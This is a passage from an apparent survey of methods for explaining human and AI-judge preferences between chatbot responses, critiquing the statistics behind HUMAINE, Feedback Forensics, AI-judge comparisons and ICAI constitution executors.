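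The researchers applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of features tested. With 31 features, an uncorrected p-value has to be below about 0.0016 to be significant. The correction doesn't account for testing five groupings. Including those would lower the threshold to about 0.0003, and 11 of the 17 differences would still be significant.

More seriously, the test treats every choice as independent evidence, even though the earlier analysis showed that slopes vary from person to person. Suppose two groups of 500 annotators make 100 choices each, and their average slopes for prose differ by 0.05. If the test counts 50,000 independent choices per group, the difference has a standard error of about 0.013 and a p-value of about 0.00008, so it easily passes the test. But each group contains only 500 people, whose slopes have a standard deviation of 0.42. Accounting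 for this variation raises the standard error to about 0.029 and the p-value to about 0.09, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

Prose has the largest τ and appears under three of the five groupings (age, education and gender). All three may matter, but tests that understate uncertainty could produce the same result. Because each test covers only one grouping, a single difference could also appear under several of them, for example if the older annotators were also the less educated ones. A model that gave each annotator a personal slope and let the average slope depend on all the groupings together would address both problems.

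The country results also cover only conversations in English, so they may not hold for French, Italian and Brazilian annotators who wrote in their own language.

### A gap between averages and the spread around them

Even when two groups really differ, knowing which group someone belongs to may tell you little about that person's preferences. Suppose two groups have average slopes for prose of −0.27 and −0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.42 within each group. The gap of 0.20 is four times the one in the last example and would be highly statistically significant with enough people, but it is less than half the standard deviation within each group.

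People in the first group are twice as likely as those in the second to prefer prose to lists (26% versus 13%), but most people in both groups prefer lists. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the first group would favour prose more 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical. Assuming the groups are the same size, membership accounts for about 5% of the variation in how much people favour prose over lists.

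A description like "Group 1 likes prose more" can be correct but still a poor guide to what a particular member of Group 1 wants. A developer would usually learn more from that person's own choices. The description is more useful for questions about populations, such as whether a chatbot trained on one group's choices would suit another group slightly less well.

### When groups ask for different things

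Two groups' average preferences may also differ because the groups asked different questions. The table shows invented results for 1,000 choices by younger people and 1,000 by older people. Each choice was between a response with a list and one without.

| Request | Younger people chose the list | Older people chose the list |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 600 of 750 (80%) | 200 of 250 (80%) |
| Personal advice | 100 of 250 (40%) | 300 of 750 (40%) |
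| All requests | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

In this example, younger and older people have identical preferences. Both want a list when they ask how to fix a tap, and neither much wants one when they ask about a divorce. But the younger people mostly asked for instructions and the older people mostly asked for advice, so the younger people chose lists 20 percentage points more often overall. With 1,000 choices in each group, that difference would be statistically significant under almost any test, and a language model asked to explain it could easily write that young people like structure.

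Comparing people within each type of request removes the effect. A researcher who wants one figure per group can average the rows, using the same weights for both groups. Weighting the two types of request equally gives 60% for each group.

In a regression, the slope itself has to vary with the type of request t:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(α + (β + δ_g + κ_t)·z + γ·ℓ)

The term κ_t accounts for lists being more welcome in some types of request than in others, so δ_g measures the remaining difference between the groups. Adding the type of request only as a control would not work, because it would change the chance of choosing response A regardless of which response had the list, and the order of the responses is random anyway.

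The groups in Community Alignment could differ because annotators started their own conversations and may have asked for different things. The strongest country result concerns drafts without an outline or letter template. Whether someone wants a letter template depends heavily on whether they asked for a letter, and people in one country may have asked for more letters. The estimates for individuals have the same weakness. Someone who mostly asks for travel itineraries will seem to prefer lists, so part of the 0.42 may reflect what people asked for and not their taste in formatting. A personalised system would still predict that user's choices well while they kept asking for itineraries, but less well once they asked about something else.

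Differences in what groups ask for can also hide a real difference in preference. If older people liked lists less but asked more often for instructions, which often suit lists, the two effects could cancel out. The categories of requests also have to be narrow enough, because "health" covers both a stretching routine and a frightening diagnosis.

### Age differences in HUMAINE

Movva and colleagues start from features and then look for groups that differ on them, whereas Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) start from the groups in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. For their project, HUMAINE, they recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK through Prolific, where all three researchers work. They set targets for 22 demographic groups, defined by country together with age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Participants chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for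 at least three turns. They then picked a winner, or declared a tie, overall and on four narrower qualities.

The statistical model gives each of the 28 chatbots a general skill θ and adds an adjustment u for each of the participant's three demographic labels. The advantage of chatbot i over chatbot j for a particular person is:

advantage = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/√3

where u is the sum of the adjustments for that person's age, ethnicity and politics. Estimating all three together reduces the risk of mistaking an age difference for a political one, which the separate tests on Community Alignment can't rule out.

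Preferences differed most by age. A chatbot's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Chance alone is unlikely to explain why age moved the rankings about twice as much, because the groups had broadly similar numbers of comparisons. Some movement would still happen by chance, especially in the lower half of the ranking, where many chatbots are statistically tied. Magistral Medium, from Mistral AI, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among older people in both countries.

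HUMAINE measures which chatbots people prefer, so a generated description would still have to explain what younger people liked about Magistral Medium. Among all participants, Magistral Medium ranked second for how smoothly it interacted, but seventh for task performance and twelfth for trust and safety, so younger people may care more about fluid conversation. They may also care more about formatting, since prose was the only feature in Community Alignment whose effect varied with age. To test either idea, researchers would need to measure the trait in each response and check whether it predicts younger people's choices better than older people's, including in comparisons without Magistral Medium.

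The age groups may also have talked about different subjects. Health was the most common, at 12.9% of conversations, followed by sports at 8.8% and technology at 8.1%, but Petrova and colleagues report these shares only for the whole sample. If older people asked more about health and Gemini was better at health questions, Gemini would rise in their ranking even if nobody's taste depended on age. Sending the same messages to both chatbots makes each comparison fair, but the groups' topics could still differ. A language model has already labelled every conversation by subject and type of task, so a researcher could repeat the age comparison within each subject.

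People over 55 also declared more ties than the youngest group (12.5% compared with 9.7%, and 39% compared with 32% on task performance). They may have noticed fewer differences or minded them less. Or they may have seen more evenly matched pairs, because an algorithm chose the pairings separately for each group and favoured those with uncertain results. A pipeline like Movva and colleagues' couldn't describe this difference, because it leaves out ties when it estimates preferences.

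HUMAINE also examined whether demographic traits interact, for example whether age matters more among Conservatives than among Labour supporters. Using tie rates, Petrova and colleagues attribute between 7% and 50% of the variation between combined groups to such interactions, but much of this could be noise. The largest interaction in the US was 2.0 percentage points, but a combined group of 500 comparisons would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the smallest US group had only about 170. The largest interaction in the UK was 8.5 points, but one UK group had only 26 comparisons, which gives a standard error of about 6 points.

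HUMAINE reports 119,890 judgements, but at five per conversation, that is only about one conversation per participant. A researcher can therefore use it to estimate how much the average 60-year-old differs from the average 20-year-old, but not how much 60-year-olds differ from one another.

### Empathy and advice on set dilemmas

Giving everyone the same questions prevents differences in topic. *Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) analysed an existing dataset in which roughly 200 people compared chatbots' advice on 100 set dilemmas, such as what to do when a relative asks for money and you have money problems yourself. Participants made just over 1,300 comparisons, covering nine models. They also filled in a questionnaire about two kinds of empathy, understanding other people's feelings and sharing them.

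People with above-median empathy ranked Meta's Llama-3-70b in their top two, though it came fifth overall. People with below-median empathy ranked Alibaba's Qwen1.5-110B in their top two. Participants described Llama-3-70b's answers as emotionally intelligent in 82% of evaluations, compared with 58% for Qwen1.5-110B.

Wang and colleagues use the same idea to explain why British participants ranked Qwen1.5-110B lower and Llama-3-70b higher than Americans did. They describe the British as more empathetic, but in their own table Americans score higher on both kinds of empathy. If anything, the country results are therefore evidence against the explanation. Only 26 participants were American, which leaves around 20 comparisons per model, so even a difference of seven places in the ranking could be chance.

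The researchers counted types of words in each model's answers to find out what wording appealed to each group. Llama-3-70b used the fewest emotional words of the nine models, even though it was the favourite of the most empathetic people. Wang and colleagues suggest that empathy can be expressed more subtly. In an example they print, the model spends nearly half its answer acknowledging the person's feelings before giving any advice. Their hypothesis is reasonable, but it isn't based on the word counts.

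The counts don't explain the overall ranking any better. The paper links the most popular model, Claude 3 Opus, to an assertive tone, measured by how often "I" comes before a verb such as "decide". In the paper's text, Claude 3 Opus has 46.3% and Llama-3-70b has 29.2%, but the chart reverses these figures. Whichever is correct, GPT-4o had the lowest share of the nine models, at 3.8%, even though it was also among the three most popular.

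With one set of word counts per model, there are only nine data points for more than 20 types of words, so some word types would match a group's ranking by chance. A generated description would have to explain single choices. An LLM annotator could judge which of two answers to the same dilemma acknowledges the person's feelings more, and a regression could then estimate whether that matters more to people with high empathy. If it does, the effect should also appear in comparisons that don't involve Llama-3-70b.

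## Feedback Forensics, which compares experts, other annotators and AI judges

Two groups are easier to compare when a researcher measures the same traits in both groups' choices. ICAI generates new principles for each dataset and What's In My Human Feedback learns new features, so their results for two groups may not cover the same traits. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) instead tests one list of 40 traits on every dataset.

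Feedback Forensics builds on ICAI and keeps its testing step. For each trait, an LLM annotator, here Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, picks the response that shows it more. The traits cover format ("is more verbose"), tone ("is more polite"), flattery and engagement, safety, and reasoning ("is more factually correct").

The toolkit summarises how well each trait matches people's choices in a score called strength. The *Feedback Forensics* app computes it like this:

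κ = 2 × (accuracy − 0.5)

strength = κ × coverage

Here κ is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance. It is 0 for a coin toss, 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for perfect disagreement. Suppose one response is more polite in 500 of 1,000 pairs, and people chose the more polite one in 300 of those 500. Accuracy is 60% and coverage is 50%, so κ is 2 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.2 and strength is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Subtracting the 200 misses from the 300 hits and dividing by all 1,000 pairs gives the same number. Strength is therefore the score that ICAI uses to rank principles, divided by the size of the dataset.

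Cohen's original formula estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator picks the first or the second response. The toolkit instead sets chance agreement at 50%, because the LLM annotator sees the responses in random order. In MultiPref, 77% of the choices went to the response stored second, so the original formula would change the score for concision from −0.29 to −0.06.

### What goes into the score

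Multiplying κ by coverage keeps rare traits from dominating. In 10,000 Chatbot Arena pairs, one response was more offensive than the other in only 70, and visitors chose the more offensive one about 87% of the time. Offensiveness therefore has the highest κ of the 40 traits, 0.74, but a strength of just 0.005.

The drawback is that strength mixes what people like with what the models happened to write.

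| Trait | Dataset | Coverage | κ | How often the response with the trait won | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | Chatbot Arena | 7% | −0.75 | 13% | −0.05 |
| Refuses to answer | PRISM | 16% | −0.33 | 34% | −0.05 |
| More bold and italics | Chatbot Arena | 60% | 0.13 | 57% | 0.08 |
| More bold and italics | MultiPref | 31% | 0.53 | 77% | 0.17 |
| More bold and italics | PRISM | 2% | 0.35 | 68% | 0.01 |

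Chatbot Arena visitors rejected refusals much more consistently than PRISM participants did, but the two strengths are equal because the paired responses differed on refusal more than twice as often in PRISM. The 0.01 for bold text in PRISM doesn't show that participants were indifferent to it, since they hardly ever saw any. A researcher whose groups judged different texts should compare κ and coverage separately. When everyone judged the same pairs, coverage is the same, so differences in strength come from their choices.

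### What a fixed list gains and loses

Findeis and colleagues compared their toolkit with ICAI and with VibeCheck, an earlier tool for describing how two models' answers differ. They ran all three on experts' and non-experts' choices for 1,000 MultiPref pairs. ICAI tested 400 principles and kept three for the experts and five for the non-experts. The experts' list included "provides more detailed explanations" and the non-experts' list included "provides a more detailed analysis", but the wording doesn't show whether these preferences differ. VibeCheck's two lists had no trait names in common. With the toolkit's fixed list, the LLM annotator labels each pair once, and those labels can be reused for any number of annotators.

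The same labels can describe a model if the response it wrote replaces the response the human chose. Meta entered one version of Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena and released another. The Arena version was more verbose in nearly every pair, with a strength of 0.97. The same comparison on PRISM would show whether Mistral-7b's answers were more concise than its rivals', a question the study of Group A left open.

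A common list also helps to check older results. ICAI and Movva and colleagues reached opposite conclusions about numbered lists in PRISM. Feedback Forensics used a different LLM annotator from ICAI's and found that participants chose the response with the numbered list about 73% of the time, close to ICAI's figure. This makes it less likely that a misreading by ICAI's annotator caused the conflict.

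But this list has gaps, as any fixed list does. ICAI found principles about level of detail, but the list has no trait for it, only "more verbose" and "provides more examples". It also has no trait for sustainability, so a researcher using only this list would have missed one of the strongest preferences in Community Alignment. Findeis and colleagues deliberately chose traits of manner and left out capabilities, so the list suits differences in taste better than differences in values. They encourage users to add their own traits or have ICAI propose some.

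### Do people agree with the labels?

These scores depend on Gemini-2.5-Flash judging the traits as people do. To test this, two of the paper's authors labelled 101 Chatbot Arena pairs on ten traits without seeing the model's answers. For each trait, they decided whether it applied to the pair and, if so, which response showed it more. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the labels matched.

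| Trait | Model and people: does it apply? | Model and people: which response? | The two people: does it apply? | The two people: which response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 82 | 95 | 68 | 89 |
| More structured formatting | 81 | 89 | 73 | 92 |
| More confident statements | 67 | 84 | 79 | 67 |
| More factually correct | 82 | 64 | 90 | 90 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | 77 | 67 | 85 | 50 |
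| More concise | 59 | 95 | 68 | 89 |
| More avoidant tone | 93 | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Refuses to answer | 97 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Ends with a follow-up question | 91 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| More polite | 74 | 87 | 78 | 100 |
| Average | 80 | 88 | 82 | 88 |

On average, the model matched people about as well as they matched each other. The comparison slightly favours the model, because the combined human label counts a trait as not applying when the two people picked opposite responses, which removes some of the hardest cases. The labellers had also designed the study, so other people might read the traits differently. Some of the perfect scores are based on very few pairs. If refusals are as rare in this sample as in the full dataset, the two responses differed on refusal in about seven pairs.

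The model's weak point is factual correctness. The two people agreed 90% of the time on which response was more correct, but the model agreed with them only 64% of the time, on perhaps 30 pairs at most. Feedback Forensics lists factual correctness among the traits that Chatbot Arena visitors favour most, with a strength of 0.11. But the model's labels for correctness tend to coincide with its labels for formatting, length and confidence, and Findeis and colleagues warn that the model's biases may exaggerate the overlap. The 0.11 may therefore reflect a preference for answers that looked correct, whether or not they were.

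The model nearly always agreed with people about which response was more concise, but it agreed only 59% of the time about whether concision applied at all. That disagreement affects coverage, which is a multiplier in the strength score, so a stricter or looser reading of "applies" would change the score even if people's preferences stayed the same.

Taking three votes and keeping only unanimous ones raised average agreement on which response showed the trait from 88% to 95%. Findeis and colleagues judged the gain too small to justify tripling the cost, so their main results use single votes. They recommend taking several votes from a stronger model to anyone who can afford it.

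### Emails, CVs and songs

On Chatbot Arena as a whole, visitors favoured longer responses (0.16) and disfavoured concise ones (−0.09). In the 2025 version of the paper, Findeis and colleagues break the votes down by writing task and tabulate the five traits that differed most. They dropped this table from the later revision.

| The response… | Professional emails | CVs and cover letters | Songs |
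|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| is more concise | 0.10 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| uses more formal language | −0.08 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| uses more personal pronouns | −0.10 | −0.04 | 0.07 |

People seem to prefer short emails and long songs. More surprisingly, they leaned against formal language in professional emails but towards it in job applications. Chatbots may write emails so stiffly that the less formal of two drafts is usually the one a person could send.

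The LLM annotator didn't treat verbosity and concision as exact opposites. It judged one response more verbose than the other in 96% of Chatbot Arena pairs, but judged one more concise in only 47%, so it probably applies "concise" only to responses that are economical as well as short. In emails, length alone made almost no difference.

The table doesn't include confidence intervals or the number of pairs. If each task had 100 pairs and concision had its usual coverage, the margin of error would be about 1.96 × √(0.47/100) = 0.13 for one task and about 0.19 for the gap between two tasks. The gap between emails and songs is slightly larger than 0.19, but it is also one of the five largest gaps among 40 traits. The direction is plausible, but the exact numbers are too uncertain to be given much weight.

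This is a real example of the problem shown earlier with invented figures for younger and older people. A group that asks for songs will seem to like longer responses than a group that asks for emails.

### Experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo

MultiPref avoids that problem because all the groups judged the same texts. For each of 10,000 pairs, it has choices from two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024. GPT-4-Turbo was an AI judge, so it picked the better response, as the people did, whereas the LLM annotator only marked which response showed a trait. Findeis and colleagues split the human choices into two expert sets and two non-expert sets. Each set has one choice per pair, but many people contributed to it.

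| The response… | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Non-expert 1 | Non-expert 2 | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| uses more formal language | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| is more concise | −0.26 | −0.27 | −0.31 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| uses more bold and italics | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

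In all five columns, experts have the weakest preferences, non-experts have stronger ones, and GPT-4-Turbo generally has the strongest. These five traits have the largest differences, so the other 35 vary even less.

The differences are small when expressed as percentages of choices. Experts picked the more verbose response in about 66% of the pairs where the trait applied, non-experts in 69% and GPT-4-Turbo in 70%. The confidence intervals are about ±0.02, so the gap between experts and non-experts is clear for verbosity and concision but could be due to chance for formal language and bold text. GPT-4-Turbo is indistinguishable from the non-experts on length but stands out on formatting, formality and bold text.

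The two expert sets never differ from each other by more than 0.02, and neither do the two non-expert sets. This suggests that noise from individual pairs has little effect. It is weaker evidence about whether other experts would choose the same way, since both expert sets come from the same pool of people.

The gap between experts and non-experts doesn't depend on using Gemini to label the traits. In the run on 1,000 pairs, GPT-4o-mini labelled them instead, and verbosity had a strength of 0.23 for experts and 0.35 for non-experts. The non-experts had the stronger preference on seven of the ten strongest traits.

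### Does the model follow simpler rules?

Findeis and colleagues suggest that AI judges may follow simpler rules than people do, and that non-experts may follow simpler rules than experts. An annotator who mostly picks the longer, tidier answer would have high strengths on length and formatting. Those strengths would be lower for an annotator who also checks whether the advice would work, because they would sometimes pick the shorter answer.

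The expert results fit this account. If experts shared the non-experts' tastes but decided about 15% of pairs on grounds unrelated to any trait on the list, all their strengths would be about 85% of the non-experts'. The figures are 84% for verbosity, concision and formality, 88% for formatting and 94% for bold text. But we can't tell from these figures what the other grounds are, because experts who sometimes clicked at random would produce the same pattern as experts who thought harder.

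The strength for formality is about a third higher for GPT-4-Turbo than for the non-experts, while the strengths for verbosity and concision are nearly the same. If GPT-4-Turbo were only applying the non-experts' preferences more consistently, all five strengths would be higher by a similar proportion. That doesn't seem to be the case, and the model may have its own preference for polished text.

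The AI judge may also just interpret the traits the way the LLM annotator does. Two language models probably agree more often about which response is "more formal" than a model and a person do, so the same preference for formality would look stronger in the AI judge's choices than in a person's. This would explain why the gap is wide for formality, which is a matter of judgement, and almost absent for length, which is easy to see. It explains the gap for bold text less well, because bold text is also easy to see.

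Shared preferences could have a similar effect. If Gemini tends to attribute good qualities to the response it prefers, any judge that prefers the same responses will seem to favor those qualities. A researcher could test both possibilities by having people label the traits in a few hundred MultiPref pairs and recomputing the strengths with their labels.

If AI judges follow simple rules, a short list of traits should predict their choices better than people's. Wedgwood and colleagues provide some evidence from newer models. With 32 features learned from the responses, the AUC was 0.61 to 0.66 for the choices of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, compared with the 0.67 to 0.70 that Movva and colleagues reached for people in the same three datasets. With a network trained on the prompts as well, the AUC rose to between 0.81 and 0.84, above the 0.72 to 0.77 that reward models achieved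 for people.

So AI judges seem more predictable than people, but not because their choices follow a few visible traits. This is some evidence that they apply complicated rules more consistently than people do, rather than using simpler rules. The comparison is rough, because Movva and colleagues learned separate features for each dataset, which probably helped them, and none of these judges is GPT-4-Turbo.

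### Where AI judges depart from people

Wedgwood and colleagues wanted to discover what AI judges favour without listing candidate features in advance. They pooled 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, learned one set of features, and computed win-rate changes for people and for each of the three judges. Because the pairs and features are the same for people and judges, the results are as comparable as those from a fixed list.

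Each judge agreed with people on 68% to 71% of pairs and with the other judges on about 82%. This looks like evidence that models share tastes that people lack, but it need not be. Suppose there is one common standard, which each model follows 90% of the time and people follow 75% of the time:

- two models agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs
- a model and a person agree on 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%
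- two people agree on 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

The last figure is close to the 66% agreement between people that Dubois and colleagues measured on other data. We would therefore expect these agreement rates if people had the same tastes as the models but were less consistent.

However, inconsistency can only weaken a preference, not reverse it. One feature contrasts concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes with flexibility and embracing uncertainty. All three models favoured the concrete side and people favoured the flexible side, so this is a real difference in taste. Both people and models preferred responses about emotions and empathy to responses about personal growth and resilience, but the models' preference was stronger by at least seven percentage points. This gap is weaker evidence of a difference in taste, because people who shared the models' taste but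 chose less consistently could also produce it.

Refusals are another likely difference in taste. People in these datasets tend to reject them, and a more consistent judge with the same taste would reject them more often. But on the feature for fulfilling harmful or inappropriate requests, the win-rate change was about six points lower for GPT-5.1 and Claude than for people. Claude was also the only judge to prefer responses with disclaimers about being an AI over ones that took a personal stance. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, and some of that training probably carries over into their judgements.

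An AI judge's choices can depend partly on the order in which it sees the responses. The order was random, and people picked the second response half the time. GPT-5.1 picked it 53% of the time, Gemini 52% and Claude 61%. Claude's 61% could be explained if it picked the second response automatically in 22% of pairs and judged the rest without regard to order. In that case, all its measured preferences would look about a fifth weaker than they are. Having the judge compare each pair in both orders would show which choices depend on position.

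GPT-5.1 also chose responses from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. Wedgwood and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards its own family, and they trace some of it to refusals. The feature for harmful requests was active in about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 preferred the OpenAI response and people did not. The average feature is active in about an eighth of pairs, so refusals may well play a part. A judge that tolerates refusals will favour whichever company's models refuse more, even if it doesn't recognise its own family's style.

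The largest disagreement was on Reddit data, where GPT-5.1 agreed with users' votes on only about 30% of 10,418 pairs of comments from legal and academic advice forums. GPT-5.1 preferred longer, more formal comments on academic questions and was less favourable towards lawsuits and surveillance equipment on legal ones. Reddit users appeared to prefer short, informal comments and, on the legal forum, automated replies that pointed to outside resources.

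An agreement rate of 30% is much stranger than one of 50%, because it means that GPT-5.1 usually rejected the more popular comment. Reversed labels could explain it, since they would turn the 70% agreement found on the other datasets into 30%. This is worth checking because the users also appear to like automated replies, although Movva and colleagues also found that Reddit users liked informal language, which suggests that the labels are right. Reversed labels would invalidate the contrast between GPT-5.1 and people, but not the findings about GPT-5.1's own preferences. Comparing the labels with the original vote counts for a few dozen pairs would show whether they are reversed.

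## What happens when a different model or rule applies the same principles

A model or rule has to apply a constitution to choose between two responses. In the ICAI experiments, language models did this, and principles written by GPT-4o worked less well when Claude or GPT-3.5-Turbo applied them. In June 2026, Clifford and colleagues measured how much of a constitution's score comes from the model or rule that applies it.

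This section separates three jobs. The discoverer is the language model that reads preference pairs and writes principles. The LLM annotator reads a new pair and votes, for each principle, for response A, response B or neither. The executor produces a single choice for the pair, either by combining these votes or by reading the whole constitution directly. One model often does all three jobs, so it is easy to mistake the model's contribution for an effect of the principles.

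### One pair and three principles

Suppose a user writes that their landlord won't return a deposit. Response A opens with two sentences of sympathy, then suggests talking to the landlord and looking into the local rules. Response B is half as long. It tells the user to send a dated letter, collect photographs of the flat, and post the landlord's phone number online if the money doesn't arrive within a week. The constitution has three principles:

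1. Select the response that acknowledges the user's feelings.
2. Select the response that gives specific steps.
3. Select the more concise response.

The LLM annotator votes for A on the principle about feelings and for B on the other two.

Majority vote picks B because more principles favour it. Priority vote picks A because it follows the first principle on the list that favours either response. An LLM executor reads both responses and the constitution, then picks one. It might pick B because B fits more of the principles, or A because publishing someone's phone number is a bad idea, even though no principle mentions this.

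The constitution doesn't specify which principle takes priority in a conflict, so either choice is compatible with it. If priority vote and the LLM executor both pick A, they do so for unrelated reasons.

### Five executors in 18 set-ups

Clifford and colleagues used three datasets (PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena) and six models: DeepSeek v3.1 Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. Combining each model with each dataset gives 18 set-ups. For PRISM and Chatbot Arena, they took 800 pairs for training and another 400 for testing. For AlpacaEval, they took 520 pairs for training and another 128 for testing.

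In each set-up, ICAI generated 400 candidate principles and clustering reduced them to 100. A program then built a constitution of 30 principles by repeatedly adding the principle that most improved the majority vote on the training pairs.

Besides the LLM, majority vote and priority vote, the team tried two executors that learn from the training pairs how to combine the votes. These were a decision tree, which works like a flowchart, and LightGBM, a program that adds up the results of many trees. The table gives the average share of people's choices that each executor reproduced.

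| Executor | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLM | 66.4% | 64.5% |
| Majority vote | 69.5% | 60.7% |
| Priority vote | 65.2% | 60.1% |
| LightGBM | 68.8% | 61.3% |
| Decision tree | 63.2% | 58.0% |

On test pairs, the LLM executor beat majority vote in 17 of the 18 set-ups and tied in the other, so its 3.8-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

The two executors made the same choice on 73.4% of test pairs. On the kappa scale from Feedback Forensics, where 0 means chance agreement, this is 2 × (0.734 − 0.5) = 0.47.

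When the LLM executor and majority vote disagree about a pair, one of them must match the person's choice. To finish 3.8 points ahead, the LLM executor must have been right and majority vote wrong on about 15.2% of all pairs, and the reverse must have happened on about 11.4%. The two methods therefore use noticeably different rules, even though their accuracy is similar.

### Whose preferences does the LLM executor use?

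The LLM executor may apply the principles more sensibly. It can account for one response being slightly less concise but much more specific, whereas majority vote gives each principle one vote. It also receives the user's question. The LLM annotator's prompt template has places for the two responses and the principles but none for the question, so majority vote uses less information unless the responses come with the question attached.

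But the model could also be picking the response it would have picked without the principles. It is prompted to choose the response that is "better overall" based on the principles, which leaves plenty of room for its own preferences. These often match people's, as GPT-4o's results on AlpacaEval without a constitution showed.

The drop in accuracy between training and test pairs suggests that the model's own preferences matter a lot. Averaged over the 18 set-ups, the principles were 71% accurate on the training pairs but only 60% accurate on the test pairs. Majority vote, which uses only the principles, lost almost nine points, while the LLM executor lost two. Majority vote was bound to fall further because the program had picked principles that suited majority vote on the training pairs. Still, an executor that relied heavily on the principles should have lost more accuracy when they became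 less accurate.

In DeepSeek's constitution for AlpacaEval, an extreme case, the median principle applied to about two of the 520 training pairs and had 100% accuracy, which is easy to get by luck on two pairs. At least half of the 30 principles applied to none of the test pairs. Majority vote matched 61.7% of people's choices on AlpacaEval, while DeepSeek as executor matched 68.0%. On PRISM, GPT-5.4-nano reached 69.3% as executor, but a majority vote over its own judgements of the principles reached only 59.0%.

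Clifford and colleagues conclude that some of the LLM executor's accuracy comes from the model, not the constitution. Their results tables don't report how accurately a model chooses without a constitution, or with an irrelevant one about cats and ice cream. Either result would show how much of the 64.5% comes from the principles.

### Rewriting principles from their mistakes

Clifford and colleagues propose ICAI+, a refinement meant to produce principles that work even with a simple executor. It first tests each candidate principle on a few pairs, usually 50. In most set-ups, it drops principles that apply to fewer than 2% of pairs or have accuracy below 55%, and accepts those with accuracy of at least 65% without changes.

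A language model rewrites the principles in between. It is given pairs where the principle led to the wrong response and pairs where it led to the right one, and has to fix the wrong choices while keeping the right ones. For example, "select the response that gives specific steps" might fail when people ask for a general explanation, so the model could add "unless the user asks for an overview".

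Many of the resulting principles have exceptions of this kind. One AlpacaEval principle favours concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity". The original method's constitution for the same dataset and model includes a principle about more specific hashtags.

ICAI+ raised average coverage on the training pairs from 14% to 51%. Average accuracy fell from 71% to 66% on the training pairs but rose from 60% to 62% on the test pairs, which suggests that fewer principles had passed the filter by luck. Rewriting seems to help beyond filtering, because a majority vote over rewritten principles did better than one over principles that had passed the same filter unchanged.

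| Executor | Test accuracy, ICAI | Test accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with LLM, ICAI | Agreement with LLM, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

The LLM executor's lead over majority vote shrank to 0.9 points, and the LLM executor was ahead in only 11 of the 18 set-ups. Without GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model, both executors averaged 66%. Their similar performance is useful because anyone can check a majority vote by listing and counting the votes, which isn't possible with an LLM executor.

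Although the two executors had similar scores, they disagreed on 21.6% of pairs, and each was right on about half of those.

They may also agree more because the LLM annotator's own preferences influence its votes before majority vote counts them. Several of the printed ICAI+ principles favour the response that is accurate, correct or complete, and to apply such a principle, the annotator more or less has to decide which response is better. Correctness was also the trait on which the LLM annotator in Feedback Forensics agreed least with people. A researcher could compare the votes on these principles with the same model's choices when it has no constitution. If they nearly always match, the principles add little.

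### Why a small decision tree can't count votes

A decision tree checks one principle at a time, and each vote determines which branch it follows next. To reproduce a majority vote over five principles, it must continue until three votes favor the same response, which takes all five votes if the first four split evenly.

Each sequence of votes needs its own path, so the tree grows very quickly. Even if every principle always favours one of the responses, a tree needs 6 endpoints for three principles, 20 for five and about 155 million for 29. Clifford and colleagues prove a looser minimum of 2^((d − 1)/2) endpoints for d principles, which is 16,384 for 29. Priority vote over 29 principles needs only 59 endpoints, even when some principles favour neither response.

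Researchers keep decision trees small so that people can read them and the trees don't fit chance patterns in the training pairs. A small tree can therefore use only a few principles for any one pair, much as priority vote does. With the ICAI+ principles, the tree matched priority vote on 95.5% of test pairs and majority vote on 83.7%.

So the tree's lower accuracy doesn't mean that the votes contain little information. LightGBM can approximate counting by adding up many trees, and it did as well as majority vote, but no better. If there is a much better way to combine these votes, LightGBM didn't find it.

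### When models disagree about what a principle means

Changing the executor doesn't affect the votes, but using a different LLM annotator may. To measure this, Clifford and colleagues had all six models apply ten principles from each discoverer to the test pairs. They then counted how often two models picked the same response when both had labeled a principle as applicable.

The paper's main text reports this agreement as 72.2% for the original principles and 73.0% for the ICAI+ principles, so rewriting the principles made almost no difference. Averaging the 15 pairs of models in each detailed table gives 72% and 73%, which supports these figures. The 73% in the paper's summary is therefore the ICAI+ figure.

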